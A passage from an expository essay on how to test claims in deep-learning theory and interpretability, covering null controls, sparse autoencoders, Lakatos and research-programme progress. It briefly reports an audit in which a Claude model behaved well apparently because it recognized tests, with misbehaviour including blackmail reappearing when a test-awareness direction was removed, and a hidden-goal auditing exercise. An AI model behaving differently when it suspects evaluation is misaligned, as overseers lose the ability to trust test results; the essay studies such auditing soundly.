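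*The Dead Salmons* turns this control into a significance test. The researcher scores her explanation on the trained network and then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to probes, simple models that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. A sentiment probe did far better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish it at any layer from probes on 100 randomized copies of the network. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that "terrible" indicates negative sentiment. For parts of speech, probes on trained BERT beat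 those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

The researcher also has to choose what to randomize. One experiment tested whether a small language model represents the locations of places, using a control that kept the trained embedding table and randomized only the later layers. A probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers eventually did clearly better than the random ones, so the model learns some geography beyond its embedding table, but a comparison with guessing would have exaggerated how much.

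If she tests many components separately, this control requires a very large number of random networks. To reach a p-value of 0.00001 for a single neuron, she would need 99,999 of them. She can instead record the highest score among all 1,000 neurons in each random network and compare her best neuron with those maxima. With 99 random networks, she can test at the 1 per cent level.

### Sparse autoencoders

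A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for meaningful directions among the activations instead. Their most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where almost all the $z_j$ are zero. Each direction $d_j$ is a candidate feature, and researchers try to work out what it represents from the texts that make $z_j$ large. Because there are often tens of thousands of features, they usually have a language model write a description of each one. They then measure how well a model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. This is the auto-interpretability score.

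Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They also tested a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the score fell almost to chance. The scoring procedure therefore does not give high scores to everything, but it does give them to features such as "the word *river*", which are easy to describe and exist before any training.

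Such features can survive random layers. If the input is a sparse sum, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has new directions but the same few active coefficients. Heap and colleagues found in toy simulations that random layers with a nonlinearity also preserve this sparsity and may increase it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The scores also separated trained from random versions better in small models, which agrees with an earlier result for a one-layer transformer by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders learn anything from trained models,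 but they do not claim that the autoencoders learn nothing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the main scores, mainly from experiments on the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, Google's open model.

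| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

All three baselines still learn something, so they are weaker null controls than they may appear. In the third, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It can therefore be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, which allows a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results show that these four measures can't establish that an autoencoder's features are meaningful, but the results are weaker evidence that the features are meaningless.

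Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were the most frequent ones, a serious limitation for anyone searching for signs of a rare behaviour. But when all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them.

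### Comparisons with simpler tools

A tool can be useful even if nobody knows whether its features are real. In 2025 three teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried to detect concepts in Gemma 2 and to steer its output towards them. Writing the request in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, the difference between average activations with and without the concept worked better than autoencoders. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on more than 100 classification datasets, including versions with few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

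The third result came from Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released a large public collection of autoencoders. They compared probes on autoencoder features with an ordinary linear probe for detecting harmful requests. The linear probe did better, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority, although it still considered autoencoders useful for exploring what a model represents.

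Kenny Peng and colleagues developed that defence later in 2025. They argued that the comparisons use concepts researchers have already named and labelled, which favours methods that learn from labels, whereas autoencoders are best at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. This is a reasonable reply, but methods for discovering concepts need a baseline too. Researchers could count how many of an autoencoder's unexpected findings hold up on fresh data, then do the same for a language model asked to compare the same texts.

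### Many explanations of one network

An explanation can pass a null control and still be one of many that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network that computes whether exactly one of two switches is on. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every subset of its parts.

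Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out which logical operation each neuron performs. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second is to propose an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when a researcher intervenes on them. For example, the network might check that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on, or it might check separately whether each switch is on alone. The team tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

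The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These counts overstate the number of substantially different interpretations, since they include circuits that differ by only one connection. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

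One cause is redundancy. Suppose neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is active. Each neuron alone is a perfect circuit, and the two circuits are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't choose between them. Ablating just one neuron doesn't change the output, which might wrongly suggest that neither matters. If the researcher instead sets the input to 0 and forces B to be active, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only A matters. Forcing A to be active refutes the explanation that only B matters, so she learns that the network uses both.

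*The Dead Salmons*, by members of the same team, recommends such additional interventions for redundancy. It also recommends that researchers report all the explanations their evidence allows instead of choosing one arbitrarily. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, have themselves been statistical remedies. This is its response to the possible objection that these are faults of particular methods and that better methods will remove them.

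### A microprocessor with a known design

A pattern can also be real, reproducible and absent from random networks without explaining much. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in 2017 in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from 1970s home computers with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. Because the chip's workings are known, they could compare them with the results of standard neuroscience methods.

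Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Transistors implement basic operations such as addition, which different programs use differently, so it would be misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen, although these transistors had no special role in producing brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings. Another method did pick out the clock signal, which is a real part of the design. None of the analyses revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

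A random-weight control would not have caught these mistakes. A chip with random wiring can't run Donkey Kong, so the "Donkey Kong transistor" would have passed this control. Researchers also need a positive control, a system whose mechanism they already know, such as a small network that adds numbers on a circle. The analogy between chips and networks is limited because training may organize a network quite differently from how engineers organize a chip, and interpretability researchers can intervene more precisely than by removing one part at a time.

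### The case for qualitative evidence

All these controls depend on a score, and the score may be badly chosen. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, warn against defining a metric, claiming that it corresponds to some property, and then measuring it rigorously. They call this cargo-cult science, because error bars indicate how precisely the metric was measured, not whether it tracks the property. In their example, a team at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with a different penalty. The summary statistics looked promising, but the team later inspected individual features and found that the statistics had been misleading.

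They argue that a striking observation can be better evidence than such a metric. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the structure was too detailed to be noise and unlike any distortion a lens produces. It would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. The arithmetic of multiple testing supports this argument. If noise would produce a pattern once in a billion looks, a researcher who has looked in a million places should expect 0.001 false discoveries.

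This argument works only if the structure couldn't have come from anywhere else. Olah and Jermyn point out that saliency maps can fail this test, because much of their intricacy comes from the photograph. They also cite the straight lines of scaling laws as a sign of real structure. However, Kaplan's team saw a real regularity in those laws and still gave the wrong advice based on its slope. A striking pattern is good evidence that there is something to explain, but much weaker evidence for a particular explanation.

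The statistical and qualitative approaches conflict less than they might seem to. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because exploration produces hypotheses rather than testing them. A researcher can find a feature by looking at examples, then choose a metric that would expose the ways her impression might be wrong.

### A global workspace in Claude

Research on Anthropic's Claude models includes an example of such controls. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Claude has a small set of representations with a similar function. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

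For each token in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the activations that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. An activation's "J-space" component, as they call it, is the part that a few of these directions can reproduce. In one experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped that direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

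A single example could be a lucky choice, so they repeated the exchange on 50 such prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. The exchange produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also ran controls for several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A concept appears in the J-space without any instruction to think of it | Give no instruction | It appears in about 0% of trials |
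| Any part of a concept's representation would change what the model reports | Exchange the J-space part or the remainder, at equal strength | 59% success with the J-space part, 5% with the remainder |
| The remainder does the reasoning | The same comparison on two-step questions | 61% and 28% |
| The remainder's effect bypasses the J-space | Hold the concept's J-space values fixed | The 28% falls to 6% |
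| The "spider" direction already contains the answer "8" | Compare the layers at which exchanging "spider" or "8" has an effect | "Spider" takes effect about 17% earlier |

A random-weight control would be little use in the exchange experiments, because a random network can't answer the questions. Comparing two parts of the same representation tests the claim better, and the remainder was a demanding comparison because it contained most of the variance.

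Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the result for reports is partly built in, because they chose the directions for their effect on what the model says. This choice also raises another possible explanation for the other results, that the J-space simply contains the directions to which the output is most sensitive. An experiment on eight passages counts against this explanation. When they exchanged "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage, the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If the exchange worked only because the output is sensitive to those directions, it should have disrupted both tasks.

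The evidence that many processes can use the same representation is more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the method may find the wrong directions for them, so the number trials can't yet be used to judge the theory.

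Gurnee and colleagues also compared their method with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier layer's activations. They report that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, particularly in early layers. The evidence for the structure therefore doesn't depend entirely on their new method.

The name "global workspace" implies more than any single control can support. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model lacks clear counterparts to some features of the brain theory, such as recurrent loops and separate processors that compete for access. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the brain theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Gurnee and colleagues' report changed before publication, partly in response to their questions. Their expertise made them well placed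 to notice where the comparison was loose, but their comments are not a replication of the experiments.

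## Telling whether a research programme is advancing

A control can show that a single claim about a network is wrong. It is harder to judge a research programme, a series of theories and experiments built on shared assumptions, because a programme can continue after many of its claims fail. Researchers kept using μP after Kosson and colleagues found that one of its assumptions held only early in training, and some kept defending the information bottleneck theory after several experiments contradicted it. Such persistence is sometimes justified, but it can also lead people to spend years repairing a theory that was never going to work.

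### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos made the best-known attempt to tell these cases apart. Karl Popper had argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls Lakatos's alternative a radical revision of Popper's criterion.

Lakatos noticed that scientists rarely drop a good theory when an observation contradicts it, and that they are often right not to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but nobody ever found it.

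In his account, a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members don't give up, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if each adjustment only accommodates the latest result that conflicted with a prediction. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new theory only if it "leads to the discovery of novel facts" beyond those of its rival.

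Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, argued in 1973 that a fact is "novel" for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if the fact was already known. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, but he had not adjusted general relativity to fit it. By the same standard, the explanation of the card networks in terms of complete sets of neurons made a novel prediction about which representations networks learn most often, although Chughtai's team had already reported that pattern.

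The Discretization Hypothesis works like a hard core. Simon and colleagues name a result that would falsify it, but a defender could answer most apparent counterexamples by proposing another adjustment. Lakatos would not object to this in itself. He would judge the programme by whether its adjustments lead to new results, as the search for the right way to scale an infinitely wide network led to learning-rate transfer.

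Lakatos's criterion has a serious weakness: it sets no deadline. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so atomic weights should be whole numbers. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 counted against this idea for a century, until chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos conceded that a person may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if she admits its poor record, but this doesn't settle when she should stop.

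### Fermi and the four parameters

Freeman Dyson was fortunate to have someone tell him whether his research programme was advancing. He and his students had been working on it for several years when, in the spring of 1953, he took his calculations of how particles called mesons scatter off protons to Enrico Fermi, whose measurements they matched (Dyson 2004, *A Meeting with Enrico Fermi*).

Fermi said that a theorist needs either a clear physical picture or a rigorous mathematical basis, and that Dyson had neither. Dyson asked why he did not regard the meson theory as a self-consistent mathematical formalism. Fermi replied that in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, the forces are weak and theorists can rely on a clear physical picture wherever the mathematics is ambiguous. The meson theory had no such picture, and its forces were too strong for the calculations to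 converge.

Dyson then asked about the agreement with experiment. Fermi asked how many free parameters he had used, and Dyson said four. Fermi quoted the mathematician John von Neumann: "With four parameters I can fit an elephant." Dyson went back to Cornell and gave his team the bad news. Physicists later discovered that protons and mesons are made of quarks, which Dyson's theory did not include.

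The number of parameters, the subject of Fermi's famous elephant remark, means little by itself. The full Hoffmann formula for language models has five fitted constants, one more than Dyson had, but Hoffmann's team fitted it to hundreds of training runs, so the fit is informative about models within that range. Fermi's other two questions matter when extrapolating beyond that range, where the formula has neither an agreed mechanism nor a derivation to support it. The central flow is better supported. Its derivation isn't rigorous, but it has no free parameters, and the picture of swings pushing the weights towards flatter regions is clear.

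Fermi's standard can also reject theories worth pursuing. The quantum theory that physicists used before 1925 had inconsistent foundations, but Lakatos discussed it as a progressive programme. In 1913 Niels Bohr used it to argue that certain spectral lines attributed to hydrogen came from helium, and experiments soon confirmed this. A theory that passes neither of Fermi's tests may still deserve more work if it keeps making successful predictions like Bohr's, rather than only fitting existing data as Dyson's did.

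### Is learning mechanics advancing?

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues published their case for a scientific theory of deep learning. They want a "mechanics" of learning that predicts, for typical cases, the course of training and coarse statistics such as the loss. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence | Example from networks | Counterpart in physics |
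|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Useful limits | Infinite width | A gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Boyle's law |
| Hyperparameters that can be studied separately | Learning-rate transfer | Scale models in engineering |
| Universal behaviour | As language models improve, their representations come to resemble those of vision models | Different materials behaving alike near a phase change |

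The resemblance to physics is weak evidence of progress, because a failing programme could also have solvable models and limits. Simon and colleagues set firmer standards. They say a mechanics of learning should start from first principles, make quantitative and testable predictions, describe training, representations and weights together, remain simple enough to be intuitive, be useful to engineers, and have clearly stated limitations. They also list ten open problems they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance, which they call a decisive test of any explanation of those laws.

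They answer five objections:

- To the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory, they reply that successful deep learning is recent, that experiments are now cheap and plentiful, and that other sciences also took decades.
- To the objection that language models are too complicated, they reply that theories of single components can help before anyone can explain a whole model.
- Some sceptics say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues compare their own work to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology, and expect to need all three.
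- Others want a theory of data instead. They reply that the field needs both.
- If AI will soon explain itself, theory might seem pointless. They expect a period in which human scientists work with AI, and they argue that overseeing AI will require theories that people can understand.

These replies establish that the project is reasonable, but we have to look at particular results to tell whether it is succeeding. Some results explained facts that were already known. In 2020, for example, Vardan Papyan and colleagues found that late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer maps all the images of one class to nearly the same point, and that the points for different classes are equally far apart. Theorists later showed that this arrangement, called "neural collapse", minimizes the loss under certain conditions.

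Other results went from theory to new facts. In the two-weight linear network described earlier, $da/dt = b(s-ab)$ and $db/dt = a(s-ab)$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = 2ab(s-ab) - 2ab(s-ab) = 0.$$

The difference $a^2 - b^2$ therefore never changes. If training starts at $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and the mode has strength 4, it must end where $ab = 4$ and $a^2 - b^2 = 3$, which gives $a \approx 2.40$ and $b \approx 1.66$. Researchers later traced this conservation, which had seemed specific to linear networks, to a symmetry. A ReLU neuron has the same symmetry, the rescaling of its incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$ described earlier. This symmetry implies that $w \cdot \nabla_w L = v\,\partial_v L$, so $|w|^2 - v^2$ stays constant when training steps are infinitely small.

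With a real step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent changes that quantity by exactly

$$\eta^2\left(|\nabla_w L|^2 - (\partial_v L)^2\right).$$

Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps along nearly the same path should roughly halve the total drift. By Lakatos's standard this is modest progress, because the prediction was derived without data from nonlinear networks and can be tested in them.

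### The charge of retrodiction

*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong response to the paper, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a useful or broad one. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly "retrodicted" known phenomena, or explained them after the fact, and that this has mainly led to more learning mechanics. It grants one notable practical exception, hyperparameter scaling, but adds that engineers could have found the scaling rules through experiments or toy models. The review also points out that learning mechanics isn't meant to find the algorithm inside any particular network, so it can't be used to audit one.

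The complaint about retrodiction is separate from the complaint about lack of use, and it is overstated. The momentum thresholds at the edge of stability, the weights predicted by central flows, and the slopes that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted for two collections of text were predictions in Zahar's sense. But they came from small networks, often trained in ways that engineers don't use. The programme has been progressive in this narrow regime, and it is not yet clear whether it will be progressive elsewhere.

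The second complaint is harder to answer. Simon and colleagues credit theory with some newer optimizers and with methods for tracing a model's output to its training data, but their leading example is μP, which is also the reviewer's. Simon told Imbue, a company that funds his research, that μP was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and is now built into how people think about scaling. The reviewer had heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with language models. Neither account is independent evidence, because the laboratories keep most of their training methods secret.

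One reader of the review found the theory impressive and interpreted its lack of practical results differently. He took its failure to connect with the best language models as a sign that the important complexity lies in the data. He compared the theory to the physics of neurons. Knowing how a neuron fires doesn't explain thought, but it narrows down which parts of the explanation must lie in the brain's larger organization.

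The reviewer gave three replies:

- Theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics that didn't apply to real networks, and an experiment from that year had already made the point about data. Ordinary networks could fit images with random labels, so any account of why they generalize has to mention what they are asked to learn.
- Simple toy models have taught people more than the heavy mathematics. Work on how networks pack many features into few neurons led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading laboratory uses.
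- If theory of the learning process has been useless, it isn't clear why theory of data would do better.

The reader had also relied on "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others when every possible dataset counts equally. The reviewer answered that these theorems apply to the learner as much as to the data, since a rock doesn't learn from any dataset. This seems right. A failed search in one place is a reason to look elsewhere only if the search was thorough, and few theorists have yet studied realistic training on realistic data.

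### Pragmatic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability has its own version of this argument. Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition on a circle, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now picks problems that seem important for making advanced AI safe and measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a goal about future ones.

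The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a full explanation of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

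The best argument for pragmatism is that researchers easily fool themselves without such tasks. Google DeepMind cites its own history as evidence. Its team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features. The designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. The team learned much more by testing predictions. For example, the linear probes described earlier did better than autoencoder features on unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's prediction.

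A proxy task can also test understanding directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to find it. Even this proxy was imperfect, because those researchers had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search.

With this approach, a proxy may stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind acknowledges the problem and recommends that researchers regularly attack their own proxies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic turn but objects that the plan never says how a researcher would notice that a proxy had failed. In the audit of Claude, for example, the subtracted direction might contain concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it would then raise the measured rate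 of misbehaviour even if the model would never behave that way when it believed a situation was real. According to Google DeepMind, many other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Choosing a direction because it produces bad behaviour would therefore bias the result. Researchers could check for this problem by subtracting the chosen direction in situations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the direction represents only that suspicion, subtracting it there should change the model's behaviour very little.

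A second risk is that a preference for quick results cuts off slow research. One commenter on the *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* page doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would change the world, and added that a ten-year limit would have made this harder. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. The history of science can't easily settle this, because equally curious people whose ideas led nowhere are mostly forgotten. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

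### Ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. His best argument is that advanced AI will probably differ from today's models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

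Gao says that ambitious work does get feedback, and cites the method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) as evidence. He and his colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then removed everything not needed for a given simple task. An influential 2022 study used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain how a model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Gao reports that the new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

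Gao admits that the comparison has limits. His team built new models to be simple, whereas the earlier study explained an existing one. Neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" with a long path to the most powerful models, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that sparse models will become efficient enough to compete with those. Gao hopes instead that researchers could learn from a fully understood small model how to understand a larger one.

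He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. Those tests therefore can't distinguish today's work from last year's, and researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes the zero scores as proof that the field has room to improve. Relying on weaker tests is the main risk of the ambitious programme, because nobody knows how closely progress on them tracks progress towards full understanding.

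Critics doubt that the goal is coherent. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that no human can hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Less than certainty might be enough, but the commenter saw little difference between settling for that and doing pragmatic work. A defender replied that pragmatic methods are limited because they usually find a warning signal and act on it, and repeatedly selecting against the signal can favour models that misbehave without producing it. A deeper understanding might let engineers fix the cause of the misbehaviour instead.

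The two sides disagree more about how to judge research than about what to try. Google DeepMind calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, but wants to judge it by results on practical tasks. Gao wants to judge it by how faithfully an explanation reproduces the network. The choice Yogesh demands in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, between understanding networks and improving a metric, is too stark. A simple method can do better on today's tasks while a slower one is still developing, so current results are only weak evidence of how well the slower one will eventually do. A better test is a task on which simple methods are known to fail. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* reasonably suggests that a programme should at least have either a way to show improvement on some task or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

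### How researchers drift into chasing numbers

Few people decide to pursue a score instead of understanding. They get there through small choices that each seem sensible.

The first mistake is to measure whatever is easy to measure. Reconstruction error could be calculated for every autoencoder and compared across designs, and it fell steadily. Korznikov and colleagues later used partly random autoencoders to show that such measurements are weak evidence of progress.

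Reporting the best result can also make a research programme look like it is advancing when it isn't. In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described several bad habits in machine learning papers, including crediting a new design for gains that came from something else, often careful tuning. They cited a 2017 study by Gábor Melis and colleagues, in which a well-tuned older language model outperformed newer designs that had supposedly replaced it.

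Choosing the best-scoring of several models can inflate the reported score, even without any tuning. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but selection would inflate the best score even if all the variants were equally good. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 would on average be about 20 points too high.

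The third choice is to add an explanation afterwards. Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers often fail to separate explanation from speculation. One of their examples was batch normalization, a popular method that standardizes the activations in each layer. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of a layer's inputs to change during training, but never defined the term precisely. Other researchers repeated the explanation as fact. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random noise after the normalization, which made the inputs shift more, and the networks still trained about as well. The explanation was probably wrong, but it had gained credibility because the method improved scores.

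Academic incentives encourage all of this. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that reviewers tend to reward technical complexity, and advise against tacking an engineering benefit onto a scientific paper. They would rather judge a contribution by what it adds to collective understanding. That is sound advice, but because understanding is hard to measure, researchers also need a safeguard against wishful thinking, such as Lakatos's demand for new predictions.

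### What automated research changes

AI agents can now run many more experiments than a human team, which makes selection bias a bigger problem. Suppose the true benefits of different ideas average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. An agent tries a number of ideas and reports the one with the best score.

| Ideas tried | Average best score | Average true benefit | Exaggeration |
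|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

The larger search does find a better idea, but it also overstates the benefit by much more. A fresh measurement of the winning idea removes this exaggeration, because the new random error is unrelated to the old one. Remeasuring doesn't help if the test itself is flawed. An idea that scores well because of a mistake in the scoring program will do so again on fresh data, and a search through 10,000 ideas has many more chances to find such an idea.

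Agents also make it easier to produce work that looks finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that as code and experiments become easier to produce, researchers will spend more of their effort judging whether a result answers the question, and the number of papers or experiments will become an even worse measure of progress.

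### Signs to watch and practices that help

When a theory fails and its defenders add an assumption to save it, someone should ask what else the assumption predicts. For instance, the explanation that weight decay cancels μP's correction also predicts how wide and narrow layers should behave late in training, and Kosson and colleagues measured this. It is a bad sign if an assumption predicts only the result it was added to explain, or if results on one measure keep improving for a long time but nobody can name a question the improvements have answered.

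Writing predictions down in advance makes these signs easier to see. A group that claims to understand scaling laws could choose ten new collections of text, publish its predicted exponents and then train the models. It should also publish the predictions of a simple baseline, such as the average exponent from earlier collections. If all ten true exponents lie close to that average, the theory could be accurate to within a few per cent and still predict no better than the baseline. Google DeepMind recommends that interpretability researchers also state what an intervention will do before trying it. It prefers predictions about the model's behaviour to predictions about the interpretability tool, because a test that relies on the tool can repeat the tool's errors.

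A stopping rule sets the deadline that Lakatos left out. Google DeepMind aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory idea shows promise, and advises researchers who have found no way to test it by then to extend the period at most once. Two weeks would be far too short for many theoretical problems, and the team recognizes that research with slower feedback needs longer. Setting the limit beforehand matters more than its exact length, because a researcher deep in a project can nearly always think of one more thing to try. Jack Lindsey, whose team carried out the audit of Claude, relies less on such rules and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind thinks this works for him partly because his team is often the first to examine a new model, when interesting discoveries are easier to make.

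Held-out tasks protect against the other kind of self-deception, in which a method gradually adapts to its test. They work best if the people developing the method don't know the tasks, as in the hidden-goal exercise. Each use reveals something about a task, so a programme that runs for years needs a supply of new tasks. Some should be tasks on which success would surprise a sceptic, and each should be accompanied by the score of the simplest available method.

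Finally, researchers need to publish failures. If 20 teams try a worthless method and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false success, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will get one. If teams publish only successes, readers will see one encouraging result and none of the 19 or so failures. Google DeepMind's account of its disappointing year with autoencoders was useful for this reason. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also learned from their failed proofs where their explanation was incomplete.

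## How much a safety decision can rest on a partial theory

Researchers can drop a failed theory and try another, but a decision to release a dangerous model may be hard to reverse. Some people therefore hold that interpretability can make AI safe only by mathematically proving that a model behaves safely. Some sceptics accept that standard and conclude that interpretability can't make AI safe, because nobody can prove that a large model behaves safely.

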